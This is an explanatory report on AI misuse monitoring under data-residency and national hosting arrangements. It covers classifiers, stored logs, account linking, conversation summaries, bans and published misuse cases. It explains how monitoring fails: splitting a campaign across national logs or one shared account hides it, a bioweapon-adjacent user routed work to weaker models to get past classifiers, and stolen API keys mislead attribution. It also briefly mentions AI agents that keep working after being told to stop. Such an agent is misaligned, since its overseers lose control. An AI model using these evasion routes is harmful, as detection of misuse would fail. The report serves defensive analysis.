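# Misuse monitoring and data residency when AI models are hosted in other countries

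## Where a prompt goes and who can see it

A request, or prompt, typed into a large AI model such as ChatGPT usually goes over the internet to a data centre, often in another country, where the model computes an answer. Many governments, hospitals and banks dislike this. AI companies now offer to store prompts and answers in a country the buyer picks, to compute the answers there as well, or to keep no record of either.

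Those records also matter for safety. AI companies forbid some uses of their models, such as help with cyberattacks and weapons. They look for violations partly by checking each prompt as it arrives, and partly by storing traffic and comparing many requests over time. This is called misuse monitoring, or "abuse monitoring" in most contracts. A company that gives up its records, or its ability to read them, may be less able to detect misuse.

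### The parties

The developer is the company that trained the model and wrote the rules for its use, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The operator runs the data centre or cloud service that hosts the model. OpenAI is both when it sells ChatGPT directly. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Azure. In that case Microsoft is the operator, and it says OpenAI has no access to the prompts or the answers.

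The customer is the organisation that signs the contract. The users are its staff or, for a public service, citizens. The host government is the government of the country where the model runs. It may also be the customer, as when a ministry buys a model for its own civil servants.

### Why states want the data at home

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, reports that three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission proposed the law partly because it fears that foreign laws could force those companies to hand over European data, in conflict with EU privacy law, and that a decision taken abroad could cut off a service. Privacy law is also a motive. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that concern about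 where data is stored grew after Schrems II, the 2020 judgment in which the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that had let companies send personal data to the United States.

Much of the argument about foreign legal access concerns the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, then the chief lawyer of Microsoft France, to guarantee that public-sector data would never go to the US government without French consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux replied under oath that he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

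Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, repeated the reassurance under oath at a hearing in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said that a CLOUD Act demand for content needs a judge and probable cause. Secret intelligence requests are harder for outsiders to check. Google's representative told the same hearing that US law lets the company publish the number of these requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

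Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services gave the deputies a more technical defence, telling them that a company can hand over only data it is technically able to reach. This is a good argument for locking the operator out, but an operator that cannot read a prompt for an American court also cannot read it to investigate abuse. Developers want to keep access to prompts so they can enforce their rules, and OpenAI describes its monitoring logs as necessary for this and for limiting harmful uses of AI.

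### One prompt, step by step

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the UK Ministry of Justice (*The next chapter for UK sovereign AI*). ITPro's *OpenAI announces UK data residency plans* reported that the agreement covered 2,500 staff and that the ministry would use OpenAI's option to store data in the UK. Suppose one of these civil servants uploads a Word file about a court case and asks ChatGPT to shorten it.

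**Login and routing.** OpenAI's systems first check the account and decide which machines will handle the request. This creates a login record and some technical data about the ministry's workspace. OpenAI can read both and may store them outside the UK, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. The file itself travels encrypted, so the network companies that carry it cannot read it.

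A prompt has to be decrypted before the model can process it. From that point, whoever controls the machine could in principle read it. A contract can specify where decryption happens. OpenAI says that requests to the US and European addresses of its API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends prompts, stay encrypted until they reach the chosen region, where its contractor Cloudflare decrypts them. OpenAI names no other regions in that commitment.

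**Preparation and computation.** Ordinary processors extract the text from the Word file, and specialised chips (GPUs) run the model on it. The prompt, the file and the unfinished answer are then all readable on the operator's machines. OpenAI offers to keep the GPU work local in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but not in the UK. The civil servant's file may therefore be stored in the UK but processed on a GPU in another country. Even where OpenAI keeps the GPU work local, the text extraction may happen elsewhere.

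Automated classifiers check in real time whether the prompt or the answer falls into a forbidden category. Microsoft says that on Azure these filters run while the model is producing its answer and store neither the prompt nor the output. The classifiers need access to readable text only briefly and don't need a stored history.

**The answer and the saved conversation.** The answer goes back to the civil servant, who can reopen the conversation later. OpenAI saves the conversation and its backups in the UK. The ministry's administrators can also view, export and delete the conversation under terms that OpenAI changed in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party log of contract changes. OpenAI encrypts what it stores, so someone who steals a disk can't read the data, but anyone who holds the key can. Customers can choose to control the keys themselves, as OpenAI's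 *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* explains.

The **abuse-monitoring log** is separate from the saved conversation, so deleting a chat does not clear the log. By default, OpenAI generates these logs for all use of its API, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. ChatGPT Enterprise, which the ministry uses, has its own terms, but the API's logging is typical.

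**Human review.** Most prompts never reach a human reviewer. On Azure, Microsoft lets its reviewers open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They call up single requests by number, from secured workstations, after a manager approves access. According to the OpenAI wording that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, OpenAI limits access to stored API data to specialised contractors and to employees authorised to use it for purposes such as engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance.

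**Deletion.** OpenAI keeps its API logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Once the log and the saved conversation are both deleted, the main remaining trace is the record from the first step that an account made a request at a certain time.

### Customer content and system data

The file, the prompt and the answer are customer content, meaning whatever users put into the service and get back from it. The login record is system data, OpenAI's term for account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and other data the service collects about its operation that contain no customer content.

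Residency promises cover only customer content. System data often leaves the country even under the stricter promises, because global companies tend to use one login system, one billing system and one set of usage statistics for all countries. An analyst with only system data might notice that a ministry account sent thousands of requests in one night, but could not tell whether they were translations or attempts to write malware.

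The line between the categories is not always clear. OpenAI's system data includes the "structured output schema", a template in which the customer lists the fields an answer should contain. An outsider who saw an empty template with fields for a prisoner's name and release date would learn a fair amount about the customer's work.

### Residency, retention and sovereignty

Data residency is a commitment to store customer content in a chosen country or region. Inference residency is a further commitment to run the model on that content there too ("inference" means running a trained model). OpenAI introduced local storage in February 2025 and inference on local GPUs, for Europe and the United States, in January 2026, according to the dated notes on its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

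Zero data retention (ZDR) limits how long a developer keeps customer content, not where it is stored. Under a ZDR contract, the developer does not keep the content after processing the request, with listed exceptions. For example, if a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review regardless of the contract. OpenAI also offers a weaker version, modified abuse monitoring (MAM), which keeps content out of the abuse-monitoring log but does not stop other storage.

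A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to keep data, and often staff and legal control, within one jurisdiction. Kosinski (2025), in *Data sovereignty versus data residency*, describes residency as a geographical category and sovereignty as a legal one. For example, an American company may still have to answer in an American court for a server in Paris.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* grades a cloud service's sovereignty on eight objectives, including its exposure to foreign law, control of its encryption keys and the origin of its hardware. The grades run from SEAL-0, exclusive control from outside the EU, to SEAL-4, complete EU control. A service's overall grade is its lowest grade on any objective, so a provider cannot make up for foreign legal control by putting its data centre in the EU. The Commission required SEAL-2 when it bought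 cloud services for itself, and concedes that SEAL-4 is not realistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware.

Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) says the proposed EU law has its own four-level scale, which runs from local storage to no interference from outside the EU, and gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. Buyers therefore learn little from the word "sovereign" on a product unless the seller names the level. The criteria in the Commission's guidance cover who controls security monitoring and who can see records of access to data, but none of them makes anyone responsible for searching prompts for misuse of a model.

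### The same prompt under five contracts

Where a prompt is stored, where it is processed, how long it is kept and who has legal control over it are separate choices. The table shows what happens to the civil servant's prompt in five products that a British public body might consider.

| Product and settings | Where the content rests | Where the model computes | Company that handles the readable text |
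|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business, UK region | UK, plus a temporary copy in the US | No commitment | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, UK data residency | UK | Possibly abroad | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, European data and inference residency | European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland | GPUs in the same region | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API with ZDR, no region | Nowhere after processing, with exceptions | Any country OpenAI uses | OpenAI, during processing |
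| Azure "Global" deployment, UK resource | UK | Any country where the model is available on Azure | Microsoft |

ChatGPT Business, a plan separate from Enterprise, offers the clearest example of content that is stored locally but readable abroad. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains that the workspace's main data is stored in the chosen region, while "a copy of every prompt and response" also goes to the United States for a limited time for safety and abuse monitoring.

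An employee with the right permissions can open a record stored in the UK from another country, even if no copy is kept abroad. Microsoft avoids this for deployments in the EEA, which does not include the UK, by placing their reviewers inside the EEA.

With ZDR but no set region, a prompt may cross several borders and a GPU in another country may process it, but normally no text remains afterwards for a reviewer, a court or a thief to find. A ministry that worries mainly about leaks and later legal demands might reasonably prefer this to a UK archive. ZDR does not help if the ministry's lawyers object to the transfer itself.

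### What detection needs

Each part of misuse detection depends on access to certain data, and a hosting arrangement can remove some of that access. A real-time classifier needs readable text only while it processes a request. Cross-request monitoring, which looks for patterns that no single request shows, needs a store of past traffic. Human reviewers need that store too, along with permission to open it and a working decryption key. Suspending an offender requires the system data that links a request to an account.

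Data residency alone removes none of these monitoring steps. It changes where the data is stored, and the developer may still be able to search it. Inference residency similarly changes where the computation happens. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps the real-time check but removes the stored data, and so most of the material that cross-request monitoring and human review depend on. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate when a customer has modified monitoring and nobody reviews the content. An outside operator such as Microsoft can run every step without the developer seeing any of it. A disconnected system has no network link to its developer, so the developer can't see any of its activity. National programmes such as OpenAI for Countries can combine several of these arrangements.

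OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or MAM responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. A ministry that accepts this term takes on a duty that the developer can no longer carry out. The ministry may have none of the classifiers, stored logs or trained reviewers that the developer used for this work.

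## What national deployment offers keep inside the country

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want more than a regional setting in an ordinary business contract (OpenAI, 2025). The company said many countries had asked for their own version of Stargate, its project to build very large AI data centres in the United States. The agreements signed since then differ widely in what stays inside the country. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's models run on local chips, while Chile's agreement involves no local hardware.

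### The offer of May 2025

OpenAI proposed to help each country build data centres within its borders and to give its citizens a ChatGPT customised for their language and culture. OpenAI and the country would also put money into a fund for local start-ups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate. OpenAI promised to coordinate its work with the US government, and its first target was ten projects.

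OpenAI promised to keep improving its safety controls, including the physical security of the data centres, as its models became more powerful. It also said that local data centres would help support "the sovereignty of a country's data". It did not specify who would operate the centres, hold the encryption keys or look for misuse, so each country has to negotiate those points itself.

### The United Arab Emirates

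The United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined first, that same month, on terms close to the original offer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States, and OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide".

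G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster, but OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). OpenAI would then be both the developer and an operator, so it could still run its usual checks on Emirati traffic.

The cluster is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus, which the US Department of Commerce (2025) announced under a technology agreement between the two governments. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the campus after Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in 2026 (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The authorities will probably spread the data centres around the country and may put some underground. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue with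 extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Storing data only in the UAE leaves it vulnerable to attacks there. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. OpenAI keeps backups in the same region as the originals, so if a customer insists on storage in the UAE, its backups are also within range of the missiles.

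In November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which the emirate's government turns its regulations into a form that AI systems can read. OpenAI's models then help officials check applications for permits and certificates, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to a rule, and they make the final decision. The computation runs on GPUs in data centres inside the UAE.

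G42's subsidiary Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The two companies will jointly build products for large organisations. The agreement could put a local company between OpenAI and many of the users. If a school's prompts arrive through Inception42's account, OpenAI may see that Inception42 sent them but not which school or pupil they came from.

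### Estonia, Chile and other agreements

A customised ChatGPT does not need a local data centre. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a version that the company was testing with students in Estonia by February 2026. The pilot adds Estonian curricula and teaching approaches to ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities. It uses the same underlying model that OpenAI offers everywhere.

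OpenAI allows localisation to affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also applies its "red-line principles", such as a ban on enabling mass surveillance, to every deployment.

None of this determines where a pupil's conversation goes. An Estonian school can ask OpenAI to store conversations in its European region, but that region covers the whole EEA and Switzerland. OpenAI does not offer a region for Estonia alone.

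Chile's agreement, signed in November 2026, is much looser. It is a non-binding memorandum that leaves the details for later, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. OpenAI announced it as a partnership to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups, with support from a US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI exports.

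The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page agreement between OpenAI and Chile's science ministry and described it in an article that GDA republished as *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The agreement does not commit Chile to a minimum purchase, or OpenAI to investing or building infrastructure in Chile. The two sides will explore using several OpenAI products, including ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI staff will join monthly working groups with the ministry.

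The memorandum leaves data processing and information security to "future contracts", which has already caused a dispute in Chile. Gael Yeomans, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, asked whether OpenAI would have access to Chilean data and for what purposes, but the memorandum contains no answer. OpenAI also does not offer local storage in Chile, so a ministry that signed a standard contract today would have to store its prompts abroad.

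El Mercurio counted ten countries besides Chile in the programme, including South Korea, Germany and Australia. By that count OpenAI has passed its target of ten, but a memorandum like Chile's is far less than the data centre partnership OpenAI proposed in 2025.

Three other governments have agreements with published terms:

- **Singapore.** OpenAI (2026) signed a memorandum with the digital ministry in May. The ministry's own release, MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, puts OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million and describes a new applied AI lab as the centre of the partnership.
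- **Malta.** The government agreed in May 2026 to give citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, according to Constantin. Plus is a consumer subscription, and OpenAI does not list it among the products that qualify for data residency.
- **United Kingdom.** The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. It has a section on exchanging technical information, which may include a new programme to share knowledge about models' capabilities and security risks.

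The British section on information exchange comes closest to addressing misuse. The partners may also develop "safeguards that protect the public" together. But sharing information about what a model could do if misused is different from reporting that a particular account is misusing it, and the section does not set up a channel for such reports.

### OpenAI's security paper for the programme

OpenAI published a short paper on security for the programme in May 2025. Much of it is about protecting the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without OpenAI's classifiers or account checks. Hosting the models in another country adds another place where thieves and spies could try to steal the weights.

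OpenAI covers three areas in the paper:

- **Model security.** OpenAI promises several layers of protection, including security built into the hardware, encryption and physical defences. It also lists insider threats, supply chains and advanced cyberattacks as risks it will spend money on.
- **Personnel.** No person or organisation gets access to OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. OpenAI says it will monitor and audit those who have access, partly with its own models.
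- **Review before deployment.** OpenAI will assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. It warns that some advanced models may carry risks that make them unsuitable for certain environments, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

These measures would help against a technician who tries to copy the weights from a server in Abu Dhabi, but they would do little about a user with a valid login who asks the model for help with malware. In the paper, OpenAI gives no procedure for detecting that user. It does not say how long a national deployment should keep traffic for investigations, or whether OpenAI or the host country would investigate. It mentions monitoring only people with access to its systems and models.

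A review before deployment can reduce the harm a user could do, because OpenAI can decide not to offer a risky model in a particular place. Any detection of misuse after deployment depends on OpenAI's ordinary usage policies and on the data retention terms in each customer's contract.

### Five kinds of local hosting

A government that asks for a "local" model could get any of five arrangements. The table lists them from least to most local control. The entries for regional storage and regional computation describe cases where the developer is also the operator.

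| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who holds the content | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional storage | The developer, possibly in another country | The developer, which stores it in the region but may process it abroad | The developer, or the customer for stored content |
| Regional computation | The developer, on GPUs in the region | The developer, in the region apart from some processing | The developer, or the customer for stored content |
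| Locally operated cloud | The local operator, on its own machines, under an agreement with the developer | The local operator | The local operator or the customer |
| Disconnected system | The customer or its contractor, under the developer's licence | The customer | The customer |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

With regional storage or regional computation, the developer still controls the model and the traffic, and the contract mostly determines what it can check. With a locally operated cloud, another company handles the traffic and may not pass any information back to the developer. The developer of a disconnected system sees no traffic. With downloadable weights, the developer may not know who its users are, and it cannot recall copies already made.

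Control of the keys is less simple than the table suggests. OpenAI lets API customers encrypt stored content with their own keys, but only through key services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all American companies. A customer that uses another key service has to sync its keys to one of those three, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. A ministry that wants its own key as a defence against American legal demands would therefore still depend on an American company to manage it. The key also protects only stored content, not a prompt that the model is processing.

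Other developers' offers fall at different points in the table. Google sells a version of its Gemini models for Google Distributed Cloud, which a customer can run in its own data centre with no connection to Google. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models for anyone to download. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure regions. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the UK government in February 2025 about using its Claude models in public services. This memorandum is closer to Chile's agreement than to a hosting arrangement.

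### OpenAI's storage and computing regions

OpenAI sells regional storage and computation to individual customers, whether or not their government has joined OpenAI for Countries. It offers storage in ten regions: Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It offers computation on local GPUs only in Europe, the United States and the UAE.

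In *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025), OpenAI wrote that requests from API projects with a chosen region "are handled in-region". However, its current API terms allow it to process and temporarily store customer content elsewhere when the region has no local computation. A Japanese hospital that chooses the Japanese region should therefore expect some of its prompts to leave Japan.

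Whether computation stays local also depends on how the customer buys the service. Organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's online marketplace can store content in any of the ten regions, but OpenAI gives them local computation only in the United States. An Emirati ministry that bought through Amazon could store its content in the UAE but would not get local computation.

Data residency costs nothing extra for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. API customers who use it pay 10% more for eligible models released since March 5, 2026. For residency outside the United States, they must also accept special retention terms, usually Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring.

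### What runs in the UAE, and what leaves it

API customers who want to use the UAE region need an additional approval that no other region requires. OpenAI does not publish the criteria and refers customers to its sales staff.

tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that when local computation began, customers could use only GPT-5.2, although OpenAI had already released the GPT-5.6 family. By October 2026 OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to ChatGPT in the UAE, and by late November the whole GPT-5.6 family was available there.

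Fewer models can run in the UAE through the API than through ChatGPT. Customers who call the models from their own software can run GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 there, but not GPT-5.6's other versions, Sol and Terra. An Emirati ministry might therefore have a model in its ChatGPT workspace that its programmers cannot run in the country through the API.

The newest models are missing from both lists. OpenAI offers data residency for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra only in the United States and Europe, and gives no reason.

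The UAE's API address also accepts some requests that OpenAI does not process in the country. For example, the Decisions API, which uses the newer GPT-6 Luna, is available through every regional address, but OpenAI offers regional processing for it only in the United States and Europe. A programmer who saw the UAE in the address could easily assume that the computation was local, so customers have to check each service and model separately.

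Several ChatGPT features are missing too. As of late November, OpenAI did not offer these to workspaces with local computation in the UAE:

- Workspace agents.
- GPT-Live, although the older Advanced Voice remains available where a workspace already has it.
- Improved memory, although ordinary saved memories still work.
- Internal search, which looks things up offline in OpenAI's own index.

In October, OpenAI also listed image generation and ChatGPT Work as unsupported, but it had removed both from the list by late November.

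The lack of internal search affects where data goes. Suppose an official in Abu Dhabi uploads a PDF of a food importer's certificate to ChatGPT Enterprise to check it, with storage and computation both set to the UAE. As with the British civil servant's Word file, OpenAI may extract the text in another country, so the full certificate could leave the UAE before the model starts processing it.

The model then reads the text on a GPU in the UAE and writes its assessment. If the official asks whether the exporting country has changed its rules that week, ChatGPT has to search the web. It cannot use OpenAI's own index, so an outside search provider handles the query under its own storage and privacy terms. The ministry can prevent this by switching off web search, but its staff would have no search at all.

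OpenAI saves the finished conversation in the UAE, though system data may go elsewhere. If a ministry turns on local computation, the setting applies to new conversations but not to those already under way.

OpenAI says it is developing a plan for customers who want more of this processing to stay in their region, but it has not published a date. The current UAE setting does not prevent OpenAI from accessing the traffic. For API customers, the required ZDR or MAM terms restrict OpenAI's monitoring more than the location of the GPUs does.

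## How developers detect misuse from traffic

To detect misuse, a developer has to search an enormous number of requests, nearly all of them legitimate, and decide what to do about particular accounts. Software sorts the requests first, and people read only a small part of what it flags.

Some leads come from outside the traffic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as possible starting points for a case. Investigators then establish what the account holder was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they were.

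### The stages of detection

Developers do not always follow the stages below in order. A tip from another company, for example, can send investigators straight to the log.

| Stage | Data it needs | What it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | The readable text of one request or answer, for a moment | Blocks or flags content that is dangerous in itself |
| Stored log | Past prompts, answers and classifier results | Nothing until someone searches it |
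| Linking of requests and accounts | Login, payment and network records | Shows that one person or group probably controls several accounts |
| Automated investigation | The log and the links between accounts | Finds repeated or coordinated activity |
| Human review | Selected text, permission to open it and a working key | Judges context and clears false alarms |
| Suspension | The identity of the account | Ends that account's access |
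| Report to authorities or other companies | The findings, with names or technical identifiers | Lets others act where the developer cannot |

### What a classifier can catch alone

Real-time classifiers work best when the subject itself is dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a researcher who spent several weeks asking Claude for help with experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this work on its stronger models, so all of the researcher's thousands of messages went to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help. This kind of block also works under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract.

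Many subjects have both harmful and harmless uses, so developers can tell little about a user's intent from a single request. Two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Anthropic's classifier, which was designed to stop novices from making known weapons, let most of this work through. Anthropic concedes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in such technical fields. In another case, a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek quotes for goods with military uses, and each request looked like routine office work.

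A classifier can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. A developer with stored traffic can run a repaired classifier over it to look for what the old one missed. But if the logs go back only 30 days, the developer can re-check only the last of those eleven months.

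### The case for comparing requests

Cross-request monitoring can find misuse that a user has spread over several harmless-looking requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* recounts an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation how remote access works and which security products would detect it. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

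OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers judge each interaction separately. It also raises concerns about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop may look normal at each step.

In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic says it keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days because its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together.

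Customers reasonably object that the developer has to keep text from a great many people who have done nothing wrong to find a few offenders, and that stored text can leak or become subject to legal demands even if no employee opens it. OpenAI says that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with promises they have made to the people they serve. The two companies agree that some misuse can be detected only by looking across multiple requests, but they disagree about whether the developer has to store the text to do so.

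The published cases only partly support the argument for comparing requests. Some of Anthropic's investigations began with a single blocked request or an outside tip, and neither requires a search of stored traffic. For many others, Anthropic says only that it found the activity through internal detections or investigations. Stored traffic was useful once investigators had a lead and needed to know what else an account had done, but Anthropic does not say how often stored traffic provided the lead.

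### An illustrative calculation

As an example with invented figures, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of benign requests and correctly flags 2% of the requests in an abusive campaign, most of which look ordinary. A single flag is weak evidence of abuse, but over 200 requests a benign account would receive one flag on average (200 × 0.005) and an abusive account would receive four (200 × 0.02).

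The developer decides to investigate every account with at least four flags. If flags occur independently, the number on each account roughly follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. For an account that collects λ flags on average, the chance of reaching four is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

The result is about 57% for an abusive account (λ = 4) and 1.9% for a benign one (λ = 1).

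This looks like a useful test, but abusive accounts are rare. If there are 100 of them among a million accounts, the developer catches 57 and also flags some 19,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flagged account in 300 is guilty. The developer can choose a different threshold, at a price:

| Flags needed | Abusive accounts caught, out of 100 | Innocent accounts flagged, out of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
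| 1 | 98 | 632,000 |
| 4 | 57 | 19,000 |
| 6 | 21 | 590 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 |

A threshold of eight flags puts almost no innocent users under suspicion, but it misses 95 of the 100 offenders. A threshold of six still misses 79. To catch more than half of the offenders, the developer has to accept thousands of false alarms and then examine what the flagged users wrote.

With the threshold at four flags, spending ten minutes on each flagged account would take reviewers about 3,200 hours. Automated investigation can reduce that time. If a second program read the stored history of the flagged accounts, cleared 99% of the innocent ones and kept 90% of the guilty ones, reviewers would have about 190 innocent accounts and 51 guilty ones left to read. Both the program and the reviewers need the text, so a developer that had kept only the flags could not do this work.

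National hosting can split the evidence of misuse across separate logs. If a campaign spreads 200 requests evenly over ten unconnected national logs, each log contains 20 requests and an average of 0.4 flags. Each log then has about a 0.08% chance of reaching four flags, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is below 1%, compared with 57% for a single log containing all 200 requests.

The ten operators could get back to 57% without exchanging prompts if they shared their flag counts and a way to recognise the same customer across operators. Someone would still need the text to tell the guilty accounts from the innocent ones.

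Misuse is also harder to detect when many users share one account. Suppose a local reseller, such as Inception42 in the UAE, sends 200,000 requests from 1,000 pupils through a single account. The developer should expect about 1,000 false flags, give or take about 30. One abusive pupil would add about three more, which the developer could not distinguish from chance.

Real systems are more sophisticated than this. A developer may act on a single flag if the request concerns a biological weapon, and one person's flags tend to cluster. But when offenders are this rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

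### Linking accounts

Developers link accounts mostly by using system data such as logins, payments and network addresses. Residency promises do not cover this data, so a developer that sells directly to customers can usually still link their accounts when the customers' prompts stay abroad.

Anthropic looks for irregular activity in these records and tries to trace it to an organisation, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It attributed one campaign to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were using Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million a day. A single coding question in a campaign like this may be harmless, so the scale and the account records are better evidence of misuse than the content.

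Account records can also mislead. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was writing software for attack drones, but eight contained only ordinary freelance work. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Software uses these keys as passwords to reach a model, so the records for that traffic would have pointed to the victims. In both cases, investigators needed to see how the accounts were being used as well as who owned them.

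### Summaries in place of conversations

Millions of conversations are too many for people to read, so developers have models summarise them. Anthropic's early system for this was Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at the company described in 2024. Claude wrote a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software grouped similar summaries, Claude gave each group a title, and the system dropped groups that came from too few accounts. Analysts could then see what many people wanted help with, such as job applications, without opening anyone's conversation.

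Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse and found a network of automated accounts producing spam to raise websites' search rankings, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In 2025 the company described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for monitoring Claude when it operates a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns of use and decide which interactions to examine.

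These methods reduce how much text people read, but the software still needs the full text. Under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the developer would have to summarise each conversation while processing it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, both announced in 2026, instead analyse text in storage that the customer controls.

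A developer that keeps its own log can search for a whole class of users at once. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic could not have run this search with a classifier that checked each request without saving it.

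### Human review, bans and reports

Human reviewers can consider facts that a classifier may miss or misjudge, such as the institution behind a research proposal. Anthropic says that, for the models covered by its 30-day rule, none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them under certain conditions, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

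If the reviewers confirm misuse, the developer usually bans the account. One dataset that Anthropic analysed contains 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations.

Banning a user ends their access to the model but doesn't undo what they have already made. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the platform, which runs on local hardware with other models.

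Developers also share findings with each other, because an offender may use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for video generators apparently run by other companies. OpenAI could see the instructions but not whether or how the operation used them.

A tip can connect such fragments. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform, and Anthropic then found an account that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account behind a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic. In both cases Anthropic still had to match the outside information to an account and examine what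 that account had done.

### A platform for virologists

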